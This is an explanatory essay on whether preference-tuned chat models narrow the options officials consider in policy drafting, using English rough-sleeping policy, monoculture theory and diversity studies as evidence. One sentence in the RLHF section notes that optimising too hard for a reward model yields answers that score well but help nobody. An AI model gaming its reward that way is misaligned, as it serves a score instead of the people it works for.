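# Do preference-tuned models narrow the range of ideas in policy drafting?

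## Preference tuning, policy drafting and the meaning of "range of ideas"

Preference tuning is a stage in training chat models such as ChatGPT or Claude. Developers collect judgements about which of two answers is better, usually from people and sometimes from other models, and adjust the model to produce more answers of the preferred kind. Civil servants now use these models to summarise evidence, suggest options and write drafts. Several research groups have found that the models' answers to open questions are very similar to one another. If the same is true of the advice ministers read, a government could choose from a narrower set of options than its officials would have found unaided. No published study appears to have counted the options in real government drafting with and without a model, so the evidence has to come from related cases, some of them rather distant.

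Suppose an official in England asks a chat model for options to reduce rough sleeping, which is a current policy issue. In July 2026 the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) announced a further £340 million, which MHCLG's *Ending rough sleeping* (2026) describes as the first phase of a five-year programme of homes and support. A promise followed a month later to offer everyone sleeping rough a route off the streets that winter. Press reports collected in MHCLG's *Coverage of national drive to end rough sleeping* (2026) treated the promise as the start of a Housing First strategy. Housing First gives people a permanent home straight away, without first requiring them to stop drinking or enter treatment, and offers support once they move in.

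The previous December, ministers had funded other measures. The UK government's *National plan to halve rough sleeping and prevent homelessness* set out a £124 million supported housing scheme, £15 million for councils to develop new approaches and £37 million for voluntary, community and faith groups. In *The Westminster Government's national plan to end homelessness*, the charity Crisis complained that the plan lacked a national expansion of Housing First and criticised the freeze on housing benefit. So a list of options from late 2025 could have been sensible and well evidenced but still have lacked the one that led the news the following summer, and nobody reading it would have noticed the gap.

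### How developers make a chat model

Training begins with a base model, which only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that responds to a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Given the official's request, a base model might similarly produce more requests in the same style, or a page from an imaginary briefing paper.

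Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the model usable by training it further to predict text, this time on example requests paired with good answers. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 examples for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for later ones. The developers of Tülu 3, a fully documented open model, used about a million, most of them written by other models. After SFT, the model responds to the official's request with a list of options.

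Next, a labeller compares two answers to the same request and picks the better one. For rough sleeping, one answer might set out six familiar measures under neat headings, while the other argues at length for a single unusual measure. The labeller has to choose, but may know nothing about housing. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single score for how much people would like it.

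In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chat model then writes answers to new requests, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chat model towards answers that score well. A penalty keeps the chat model close to its starting point, because the score only approximates what people want, and optimising for it too hard produces answers that score well but help nobody. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but adjusts the chat model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. According to the survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), DPO is much easier to run and has become a standard choice for models whose weights anyone can download. The survey also covers a method in which the model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles, which reduces human labelling.

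In the basic procedure, labellers compare answers two at a time. Nobody checks whether a hundred answers to the same request cover the range of relevant ideas between them, so a model loses no reward by returning the same well-liked list every time. The penalty discourages this repetition, and experiments are needed to show how the reward and the penalty balance.

Current commercial models are also trained very differently from this three-step recipe. Lambert writes that by 2026 leading models go through many rounds of post-training (everything developers do to a base model after pretraining), including reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer can check. Developers do not publish their full recipes. If two such models give the official the same six options, preference tuning is one of several possible causes.

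### Why one request can get different answers

A chat model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. A different draw early on can change the direction of the whole answer.

Suppose the model has written "The most promising option is" and only three continuations are in play: "housing" with a probability of 62%, "supported" with 30% and "prevention" with 8%. A setting called temperature, $T$, sharpens or flattens these odds. The software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

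$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. At 0.5 they become about 80%, 19% and 1%, so the official could ask fifty times and see few answers, if any, that start from prevention. At 2 they become 49%, 34% and 17%.

A second setting, top-p, discards unlikely tokens. With top-p at 0.9, the software keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. At a temperature of 1, "housing" and "supported" already reach 92%, so "prevention" is dropped. (A real model could still reach the idea of prevention later in the answer or through other words.) In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used the same temperature and top-p for their main tests of how much models repeat themselves. Raising the temperature doesn't simply solve the problem, because they note that higher values tend to produce incoherent text.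 Most officials ask once and read the answer without ever changing these settings, although one Singaporean government tool lets users adjust how creative the answers are.

### Where lost variety costs most

In policy drafting, an official gathers evidence, lists options, chooses among them, writes the text and tests it on others, such as colleagues, ministers, councils and charities. The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026) formalises the early steps for proposals that spend significant public money. Officials state why government should act and what it wants to achieve, draw up a longlist of options, cut it to a shortlist, and compare costs and benefits until one preferred option remains.

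A loss at the evidence step does harm, but the official can repair it. The UK government's *HRS strategy analytical annex* attributes the rise in rough sleeping since 2010 to causes including limited housing options, cuts to support services and growing numbers of people on the streets with restricted eligibility for public funds. If a model's summary left out the last of these, some policy options would probably be lost too, but the official could check the summary against the annex. Similar prose at the writing step does little harm, and the choosing step is supposed to narrow the options.

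At the options step there is no document to check against. The UK government guidance gives the reason for a broad longlist as avoiding narrow thinking and the risk of overlooking better options, and concedes that officials are often tempted to skip the step and go straight to detailed costing. It then asks for a shortlist of around five, typically made up of:

- business as usual;
- the least that would meet the objectives;
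- the "preferred way forward";
- a more ambitious version of it;
- a less ambitious version of it.

If the longlist contained little besides supported housing, the shortlist could consist of present arrangements and four supported housing schemes that differ only in size. The minister would then have five options but only one idea for change. Officials may add options that differ in kind, and they may have to reopen the longlist if new evidence shows that the shortlisted options fail, but a merely adequate shortlist gives them no reason to do either.

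The final step, testing the draft on others, can reveal gaps. Crisis caught such a gap with Housing First, but only after the plan was published.

Officials already use models at this stage. *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, reports growing use of them to gather evidence and suggest interventions. It warns that models tend to give "standard" answers and rarely propose anything radical unless the user pushes them to. In the paper's scenario, officials curate a longlist generated by a model. Because curating can't add missing options, the Institute relies on officials to supply them from their own ideas and their knowledge of how services work. The paper offers informed judgement without measurements, and it dates from early 2025, several generations of models ago.

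### Wording, ideas and positions

"Range of ideas" can refer to the wording, the ideas or the positions in a set of drafts, and each can narrow separately. Wording narrows when every draft speaks of "a joined-up, person-centred approach". Ideas narrow when every draft proposes supported housing and none proposes, say, work with prisons, an area where the UK government's *Strategy Action Plan* commits departments to halving the number of people on probation who are homeless on their first night out. Positions narrow when every draft discusses the housing benefit freeze but calls only for "a careful review", instead of some arguing to end the freeze and others to keep it.

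Experiments show that these can change separately. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, drew 16 answers to each of 500 requests from models trained with SFT alone and from models trained with SFT and then RLHF. They scored variety of wording, variety of meaning, and logical variety, which was based on how often sentences from different answers contradicted or implied one another. On summaries of Reddit posts, RLHF sharply reduced variety of wording and meaning but left logical variety roughly unchanged. In early trials on general instructions, they found no meaningful difference and suspected that their measures, designed for short texts, did not work well on longer ones. The main model had 7 billion parameters, small even for its day, and summarising a Reddit post is very different from policy work. Still, a fall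 in one kind of variety should not be taken as a fall in all of them.

Newspaper debates are closer to the official's task. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays from five current model families with essays that people had written for the same *New York Times* debates. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models made the same main argument, roughly that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued that; others wrote about religious ritual, advertising, or how cultures differ over what counts as clean. The models' essays therefore covered a narrower range of ideas in this debate. Across debates with two clear sides, the models' essays backed the proposition slightly more often than the human essays did (56.1% against 49.7%), but fewer of them took a strong stance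 either way (63.4% against 76.1%). An official who checked only that both sides were represented would have missed most of these differences.

### One model, many models, many people

Where the narrowing happens matters as much. The official might put the same request to one model ten times and get ten versions of one list, which Jiang and colleagues call repetition within a model. The official might then try a rival company's model for a second opinion and get the same list again, which is similarity across models. Similarity across models is the more awkward problem because switching models, the obvious remedy for a repetitive one, would not help.

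Different people may also produce similar texts. If forty councils each used a chat model to bid for the £15 million that ministers set aside for fresh approaches to long-term rough sleeping, every bid might be better than the council would have managed alone, yet the forty together might contain fewer ideas. Only the ministry would be in a position to notice the loss, because it would read all the bids. Neither kind of similarity between models guarantees this outcome, since people edit, reject and add to what a model suggests. This case matters most for policy, but it is also the hardest to study, because researchers need texts from many people working with and without a model.

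### Scoring how alike two texts are

Researchers cannot compare every pair among thousands of answers by hand, so many rely on embedding similarity. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow. Texts with related meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and around 0 when the texts are unrelated.

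*Computing Embeddings*, a page in the documentation for the widely used software library Sentence Transformers, compares three sentences. "The weather is lovely today" and "It's so sunny outside!" have a similarity score of 0.67, though they share no important word. "He drove to the stadium" scores 0.10 against the first and 0.14 against the second. Embedding models have different scales, so 0.67 from one may not mean the same as 0.67 from another.

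The score reflects everything that two texts have in common, and two answers to the same request share a good deal whether or not they agree. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected. Answers to unrelated requests scored about 0.11. Answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between a fifth and a third of such pairs passed 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence. Similarly, a page recommending Housing First and a page recommending work with prison leavers could score high because both are about rough sleeping, councils, support and money, even though an official choosing between them would call them different options.

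People who have looked at the evidence disagree about whether preference-tuned models narrow the range of ideas in policy drafting. Some say they do, because officials who rely on the same few models will start from the same few options. Others say the effect is small or harmless, because much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question, and colleagues, ministers and consultation can put back what a model leaves out. A third group says models widen the range, because an official working to a deadline can get through more evidence and options with a model than alone.

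## The case that shared models narrow policy ideas

People who expect narrowing argue that preference tuning pushes each model towards the answer that most raters like, so rival firms' models end up giving similar answers. They argue that officials start from those answers, so many offices consider the same few options, even if the officials in each office think they have searched for themselves. Experiments support the claims about models, but there is little evidence on how officials work. The conclusion about many offices is an inference that relies on a theory computer scientists developed to study hiring.

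In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked base and post-trained models from eight open families for the best or most promising solution to climate change, using each of 64 wordings 50 times. They sorted the replies into 48 topics and estimated how post-training changed the chance that each topic came up. They report that the general models' answers converged, while a model specialised in climate questions kept a broader range. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it does not isolate the effect of preference tuning. The prompts also asked for one solution in one sentence, and an official who asked for twenty options would leave more room for unusual ones.

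Jiang and colleagues found that models from different companies often answer open questions alike, though how far that similarity extends to ideas is disputed. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that language models' choices were substantially more alike than people's in experiments where participants had no reason to make the same choice or different ones.

The evidence on officials is partly anecdotal. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, a study of Germany, Switzerland and the UK by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, cites an interview with the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger. He said he often spends one to two hours a day with a chatbot, giving it his loose thoughts and asking for a structure and two or three more ideas. His ministry, however, told AlgorithmWatch that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister, which suggests how hard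 this is to study. AlgorithmWatch infers that apparent consensus among officials could come from similar chatbot answers to similar prompts.

The group's most dramatic example is the formula behind new US tariffs, though it admits nobody can prove the formula came from a chatbot. In April 2025, observers worked out the formula and noticed that several chatbots offered the same one when asked how to solve trade deficits, along with warnings that it was extremely simplistic. If officials did take it from a chatbot, every step of the group's argument held in that case. But a person could also have come up with so simple a formula.

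### How a more accurate algorithm can leave everyone worse off

Crop monocultures are dangerous because one disease can destroy the whole crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that decision-makers who all rely on one algorithm can do worse even without a comparable disaster.

Their model has two firms, each hiring one person from the same list of candidates. Each candidate is worth the same to both firms, but neither firm can observe that worth directly. A firm can rank the candidates by its own judgement or use an algorithm that is more accurate on average. The firms' own judgements err independently, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking, with the same mistakes. A firm chosen at random hires the top candidate on its ranking, and then the other hires the highest remaining candidate on its own ranking.

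Take three candidates worth 10, 5 and 0. A firm's own judgement puts the best one first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average worth of a firm's hire under the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use. (In that model, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor, here 2 for the firms and 2.2 for the algorithm.)

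| | Rival uses its own judgement | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own judgement | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.41 | 6.19 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms use it. Each then gets 6.19, slightly less than the 6.21 it would have had if the algorithm did not exist.

When both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second does worse. The first firm's hire is worth 7.39 on average, up from 7.14 when both firms use their own judgement. But the second firm must take the runner-up from the same ranking, who is worth 5.00 on average. If both firms had used their own judgement, the second would have assessed the remaining candidates itself, and its hire would have been worth 5.27 on average. The second firm therefore loses 0.27, slightly more than the 0.25 the first firm gains.

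The general proof follows the same lines. Start with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the firms' own judgement. A firm whose rival uses it does better to judge independently. Now improve the algorithm until that firm no longer cares which method it uses. Write $U_H$ for what a firm gets by hiring first on its own judgement. Write $U_{AH}$ and $U_{HH}$ for what it gets by hiring second on its own judgement, after a rival who used the algorithm or the rival's own judgement respectively. The two firms' combined result when both use the algorithm, $W_{AA}$, is then

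$$W_{AA} = U_H + U_{AH} < U_H + U_{HH} = W_{HH}$$

The first equality holds because the firm is indifferent between the two methods. The inequality holds because a more accurate rival leaves worse candidates behind. If the algorithm improves very slightly, both firms strictly prefer it but still end up worse off.

The proof needs two assumptions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must still be better, on average, than its second. Second, a firm must do better, on average, when it hires after a less accurate rival than after a more accurate one. Both always hold in the Mallows model. In the Plackett–Luce model, which is also standard, sharing a ranking has no effect, and if the algorithm is much better than the firms' own judgement, everyone gains from it.

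The harm can also be tiny. In an example with three firms, Kleinberg and Raghavan got an average result of .551 with the shared algorithm and .552 without it. In another, with two firms, the loss was about 4%, though they could also construct cases in which a positive total turned negative. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

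### Ten cities choosing a policy

If one firm hires a candidate, the other firm cannot, but a council that adopts Housing First leaves it available to every other council. Councils that share a model therefore don't lose the best option to a rival, but they still lose the value of a fresh look at the options.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics supposed, though Raghavan helped write the original theory. They still think that a failure to explore may be the most compelling objection to it. In their model, people arrive one after another and choose between two options with unknown success rates, each picking the option with the better record so far. If everyone sees every earlier result, a run of bad luck can make them all abandon the better option for good. If people are split into groups that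 see only their own group's results, one group may abandon the better option while another may well keep trying it. They prove that, over a long enough period, a single pool is more likely than separate groups to misjudge which option is better.

They consider this a strong reason to prefer variety wherever anyone can choose any option, which is true of most policies. But the comparison with chat models is loose, because the harm in their model comes from sharing a record of results, which governments usually do on purpose.

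A made-up example shows what is at stake. Ten cities each need a policy on rough sleeping. A city that works alone finds a good one with probability 0.7, independently of the others. A city that copies a shared chat model gets a good one with probability 0.8, but all the copying cities get the same policy. If $m$ cities work alone and the rest copy, the chance that no city finds a good policy is $0.2 \times 0.3^m$. (If all ten work alone, it is $0.3^{10}$.)

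| Cities working alone | Expected number with a good policy | Chance that no city has one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 1 in 5 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 6% |
| 2 | 7.8 | 1.8% |
| 5 | 7.5 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 10 | 7.0 | about 6 in a million |

Each city does better by copying the model, and on average so do the cities together. The last column matters if cities can recognise a success elsewhere and adopt it later. In that case, ten cities working independently would almost certainly all end up with a good policy, but if all ten copied the model, there would be a one in five chance that none ever saw one. This risk depends on nearly every city relying on the model, since a single independent city cuts it by more than two thirds.

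The example understates the chance that cities working independently will all fail together. Officials in different places read the same reports and hire from the same universities, and Hedden and Raghavan make the general point that people's errors are correlated too. Suppose that half of each city's 30% chance of failure comes from a mistaken belief that all ten cities either share or avoid. The chance that all ten fail is then at least 15%, even though each works alone. That is much closer to the 20% chance with the shared model than in the original example, so the case for narrowing needs evidence that officials without models think of different things.

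### The same people failed everywhere

Averages across cities can hide who bears the failures. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied cases in which every decision-maker rejects the same person, which they call outcome homogenisation. If two lenders each wrongly reject 20% of applicants, and their errors are unrelated, both will wrongly reject the same applicant about 4% of the time. If the actual figure is 12%, double rejections are three times as common as chance would produce. The researchers use this ratio as their measure because two sets of lenders can have identical error rates and still differ greatly in how many people are rejected by every lender.

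They then tested whether systems that share components fail the same people. They trained sets of models on US census and German credit records, using either the same sample for every model in a set or separate samples from the same source. Sharing the sample generally raised the ratio, though not every time. Results were mixed for models built on a common foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks. In tests on photographs, models trained from scratch had more failures in common than those with a shared foundation, the opposite of what the team expected. The models tested were small classifiers from before ChatGPT, so the results are only weak evidence about drafting.

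A similar worry applies to policy. Some people sleeping rough have restricted eligibility for public funds, and a council that overlooks them will probably offer them nothing. They may still find help a few miles away if another council has thought of them, but not if every council works from similar lists that leave them out. This is an inference from the hiring case, and nobody has shown it happening.

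Hedden and Raghavan have a good reply to the worry about monoculture in hiring. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people go without work whether or not the firms share an algorithm, so sharing one changes who loses out but not how many. But the reply depends on the number of jobs being fixed. They concede that film awards are different because every jury could choose the same actor, so a shared ranking would probably leave more actors without a prize. Lists of policy options are more like film awards, because forty councils could all list the same six options.

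### Whether rival models count as independent

Councils buy models from different firms. If those models made unrelated mistakes, the councils would be much like the independent cities in the example. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this with more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer gave the same wrong answer more often, but so did more accurate models from different developers. This suggests that rival products may become more alike as they improve.

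The same team simulated a job market in which language models ranked real CVs. Among the arrangements that used models, firms hired worst when they all relied on one model picked at random. They hired best when each used a recent (2024) model from a different developer, even though those models were more alike than a random selection. Their accuracy made up for the lost variety, which complicates the case that shared models do harm.

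Two models can also agree because some questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) point out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that strangers who sit the same exam tend to miss the same hard questions. When they allowed for difficulty, much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated, and the similarity appeared only after they added other firms' models. Statistics alone therefore cannot distinguish a blind spot common to every model from a hard question.

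*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also examined confidence and found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some confident wrong answers to difficult science questions, but its sample of 46 questions was too small for firm conclusions. All of these tests have right answers, so models that make the same mistakes on them may still omit different options when listing policies. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) nevertheless recommends that governments monitor similarity across the whole market and perhaps subsidise systems that differ from the mainstream.

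### Varied problem-solvers and able ones

Another argument, for variety among problem solvers, predates language models. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, simulated a search for the highest value among 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Every solver had three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It moved forward whenever one of those steps reached a higher value and stopped when none did. The next solver then continued from that point. As a team, the ten solvers who did best individually reached an average of 92.56, while ten drawn at random reached 94.53. The best solvers had similar step lengths, so they got stuck at similar points.

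To explain the result, Hong and Page also offered a theorem, which people often summarise as "diversity trumps ability". The theorem assumes that no solver always finds the best answer, but that whenever one gets stuck short of it, another can make progress.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both the theorem and the simulation in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She argued that the theorem was wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. The proof allows unlimited copies of each solver, so the "best" team consists of copies of a single solver who sometimes gets stuck. The random team includes at least one copy of every solver, and the assumptions guarantee that all the solvers together will succeed. When Thompson reran the simulation, teams chosen for maximum diversity did worse than a typical random team. She concluded that randomness had helped, a familiar effect in computing.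 A later replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, found that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models cannot reliably show when.

Thompson's objection is strong against Page's use of the theorem to give advice on hiring staff. As she says, ten copies of one algorithm would paint the same wall ten times, and ten people probably would not. Her objection is weaker when the theorem is applied to shared chat models, because fifty officials who put the same request to one model are consulting something close to fifty copies of one solver. The theorem is still trivial, and it does not show how large the loss would be. It also assumes that everybody agrees on which answer is better, which is not the case in housing policy.

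### Editing and debate

The firms in the hiring model follow their rankings mechanically, whereas officials edit and debate what a language model gives them. This weakens the theory considerably, because only a few people need to depart from the common advice for a group to explore other options. Hedden and Raghavan cite results showing that a shared system can still find the best option if people's preferences differ enough or if a fraction of them ignore its recommendations. One housing officer who distrusts the language model, or who used to run a hostel, might be enough to add another option to the list.

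Supporters of the narrowing view can answer that editing mostly improves the options already on the page, and that people who start from the same list will debate only those options. Experiments on writers can test whether people do stay close to a model's suggestions.

They can also point out that nobody is responsible for maintaining variety. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writers who gain from meeting readers' expectations and whose distinctiveness benefits others more than themselves. Sensible writers therefore conform more than is good for the group, even though none of them uses up anything another needs. The paper is about the form of language, not ideas, but the same incentive would apply to the forty councils bidding for money, since a conventional bid is safer for each of them.

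The theory fits best where many bodies choose separately, as councils do. A national plan is a single choice by one government, so the independent attempts have to come from the officials, advisers and charities who suggest options before ministers decide. A shared model would do the most damage if all of them consulted it before speaking to one another.

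## The case that the narrowing is small or harmless

Sceptics can accept that preference-tuned models repeat themselves and still doubt that this harms policy. A repetitive model may give an official more usable options than a varied one. Some government work should come out the same every time. An official also reads one draft rather than fifty, and then changes it. Most of the evidence for these arguments comes from computer programs and everyday advice, so their strength depends largely on how well that evidence applies to policy.

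### Counting only the usable answers

Strings of random words would score very well on most measures of variety and help nobody. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore count only answers that pass a test of quality. Their measure, effective semantic diversity, is

$$\frac{\text{number of valid answers that differ in meaning}}{\text{number of answers drawn}}$$

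To use it, researchers need a way to decide whether two answers really differ. The team chose computer programs because their results can be compared by running them. They took 108 programming-competition problems and removed the question, leaving only a description of the input, such as a list of entries with four numbers each. A model could write any program that accepted that input. The team drew 32 programs per task from each model. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two valid programs counted as different if they gave different results on at least one input, however similar the code looked.

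The models came from the Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Tülu families, which are all now old and include versions with and without preference tuning. Preference tuning made the programs more alike in wording and structure, and less varied by embedding scores. But the preference-tuned models wrote more distinct valid programs than models with SFT alone. This gain was large for models trained with reinforcement learning and too small to distinguish from chance for models trained only with DPO.

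Shypula and colleagues found that the preference-tuned models' entire gain in diversity came from writing more programs that worked. Among valid programs, those from the preference-tuned models were more repetitive than those from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) models.

A model can repeat itself more and still be more useful, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a council asks each of two models 20 times for one way to reduce rough sleeping. The tuned model gives a usable option 95% of the time, always from the same eight. The untuned model gives a usable option 25% of the time, spread evenly over 40 possibilities, and its other answers are all different and unusable. On average, the untuned model returns about 20 different answers, of which 4.7 are usable, while the tuned model returns about eight, of which 7.4 are usable.

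Real models show a similar trade-off. For Llama 3 8B, *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) reports that the base model's answers fell into 3.15 times as many groups by meaning, while the post-trained version scored 5.95 times higher on quality. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports that extra uncertainty about the next token raised variety of meaning nearly three times as steeply in fine-tuned models as in base models. A fine-tuned model could still vary less overall if it has become much surer of each token.

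The weak point in this argument is its comparison of tuned models with ones that often fail. In the example, the untuned model supplies more usable options than the tuned one once just over 40% of its answers are usable. At 90%, it would supply nearly 15 usable options in 20 requests, twice as many as the tuned model. Current models seldom return nonsense when an official asks for policy options, so a developer who trained one differently would probably lose few valid answers. That would leave the repetition among valid answers, which preference tuning made worse.

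Results outside programming are also less favourable. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarise Reddit posts and then tested it on news stories. Its summaries scored 0.46 for variety of meaning after SFT, 0.24 after DPO and 0.21 after PPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. They scored 0.41 after KTO, another preference-tuning method, so the size of the loss depends on the method. These scores don't measure quality, so they can't refute the finding about programs, but they show a large loss of variety in ordinary prose.

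Shypula and colleagues also applied their measure to stories, using 100 writing prompts, and reported that preference tuning helped there too. This result needs more caution because a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged both the quality of the stories and how much they overlapped. In addition, the paper's appendix shows that for Tülu 3, the SFT models scored slightly higher than those trained with reinforcement learning.

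Policy options, like stories, can't be tested by running them on a computer, so someone has to judge whether they are good enough. A judge who favours familiar proposals will reject unusual ones, and the measure would then show no loss because it excludes rejected answers. In late 2025, for example, an assessor could reasonably have marked down a national expansion of Housing First as too far from current plans. A model that never suggested the expansion would then have scored as well as one that did.

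### Where sameness is right

Repetition is a fault only if the request has more than one good answer. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) sorted requests into eight kinds and defined a useful difference between two answers for each kind. They asked GPT-4o each of their questions five times and counted how many of the five answers differed in that way. Here are four of the kinds, with examples about rough sleeping and the average counts at a temperature of 1.

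| Kind of request | Example | Useful difference | Distinct answers out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | How much did ministers give the supported housing scheme? | None | 2.11 |
| Factual account | Why has rough sleeping risen since 2010? | Factual perspective | 1.13 |
| Practical problem with many solutions | How could a council house people leaving prison? | Solution or strategy | 1.30 |
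| Advice or opinion | Should the housing benefit freeze end? | Viewpoint | 1.19 |

Much of what government writes belongs in the top row. English homelessness law gives "priority need" a legal meaning, and guidance that varied the phrase to "urgent need" or "serious need" could lead councils to apply different tests. Two people in the same position who ask what help the law entitles them to should get the same reply. Ten summaries of the same evidence should list the same causes. In all this work, a model that gives one answer every time is doing its job, provided the answer is right. (If it is wrong, everyone gets the same mistake, though one correction may then fix them all.)

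Listing options belongs in the lower rows, where the counts support the critics. GPT-4o averaged barely more than one viewpoint across five attempts at advice, but more than two different answers to questions with one correct answer. Part of this contrast comes from the choice of questions. Most of those with one correct answer came from a quiz designed to be too hard for strong models, and wrong guesses vary. Claude Sonnet 4 showed almost no contrast, averaging 1.28 distinct answers on such questions and 1.25 on advice. But no commercial model in the study offered much variety on advice unless the researchers asked for it. Most of the requests for advice were personal, such as what to buy for Mother's Day, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

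Jain and colleagues report one result that supports the sceptics. When they gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct further preference tuning, using DPO in some runs and a form of reinforcement learning in others, useful variety did not collapse and sometimes rose. But the model had already been preference-tuned, so much of any loss could have happened before their experiments.

People who work with a model may also converge more on some tasks than on others. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (2026) had 20 students solve four programming problems each. The students could use GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, running GPT-4.1, for two of the problems and had no help, not even a web search, for the other two. Each pair included one problem that called for an efficient algorithm and one more open-ended design task, such as designing a calendar application.

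The researchers compared solutions to the same problem, leaving out those that were wrong. Assisted solutions to the algorithmic problems were 44.9% closer together by embedding distance than unassisted ones. Only two of the four algorithmic problems had enough assisted and unassisted solutions to compare, but assisted solutions were closer together in both. On the design problems, assisted solutions were 15% further apart, but this difference could easily be due to chance, and its direction varied across the four problems. When the researchers counted distinct ideas by hand, they found no significant difference on either kind of task.

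This pattern is close to ideal for the sceptic's case. Across both kinds of task, 32 of the 40 assisted solutions were fully correct, compared with 18 of the 40 unassisted ones, and students who converge on a good algorithm have lost little. When the problem was open, as it is when an official lists options, the solutions stayed about as varied as before.

This study is the best evidence on the sceptics' side, but it is limited. With 20 design solutions in each condition, spread over four problems, it could have missed a moderate narrowing. Designing a calendar also differs from choosing a housing policy, because a student can vary the calendar's features and layout without finding a different purpose for it. The policy equivalent would be a shortlist containing only supported housing schemes.

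### One official, one draft

An official who asks a model only once sees a single answer, so its value depends on how many good options it contains. Counting the differences between answers can miss this entirely. A model that gave everyone the same list of twelve sound options would get the lowest possible score for variety, yet an official who had thought of only five would gain from reading it. Some of the measured similarity may also reflect only a shared topic, as critics of the similarity thresholds argue.

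The official then edits the draft, and the way people work with a model may affect the result. In a study by Saghi and colleagues, students who came up with the ideas themselves and used Copilot to write or check the code produced more varied solutions than those who relied on it for ideas. But editing may not be enough, because students in the same study spent significantly less time generating ideas when Copilot was available, and four of them pasted in the whole problem. One student admitted feeling pressure to give up and ask for the answer, and an official on a tight deadline would presumably feel the same pressure.

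Even if each official edits carefully, a problem remains when many offices ask a model the same thing. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) notes, in reviewing earlier work, that post-training reduces variety more among answers to a single request than across answers to different requests. An official who asks a model about housing on Monday and bus fares on Tuesday may therefore notice little repetition, but the loss of variety is greatest when forty councils all ask about rough sleeping.

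The two imaginary models from earlier illustrate how the balance shifts. Suppose each council asks once for a single option. The table gives the average number of different usable options the councils receive between them.

| Councils asking | Tuned model | Untuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 4.7 |
| 40 | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| 200 | 8.0 | 28.6 |

A single council does far better with the tuned model, and so do twenty councils together. With forty councils, the untuned model is slightly ahead, and with two hundred it supplies more than three times as many usable options as the tuned one. Sceptics and critics can therefore both be right about the same model, because sceptics are thinking of one official while critics are thinking of the whole system.

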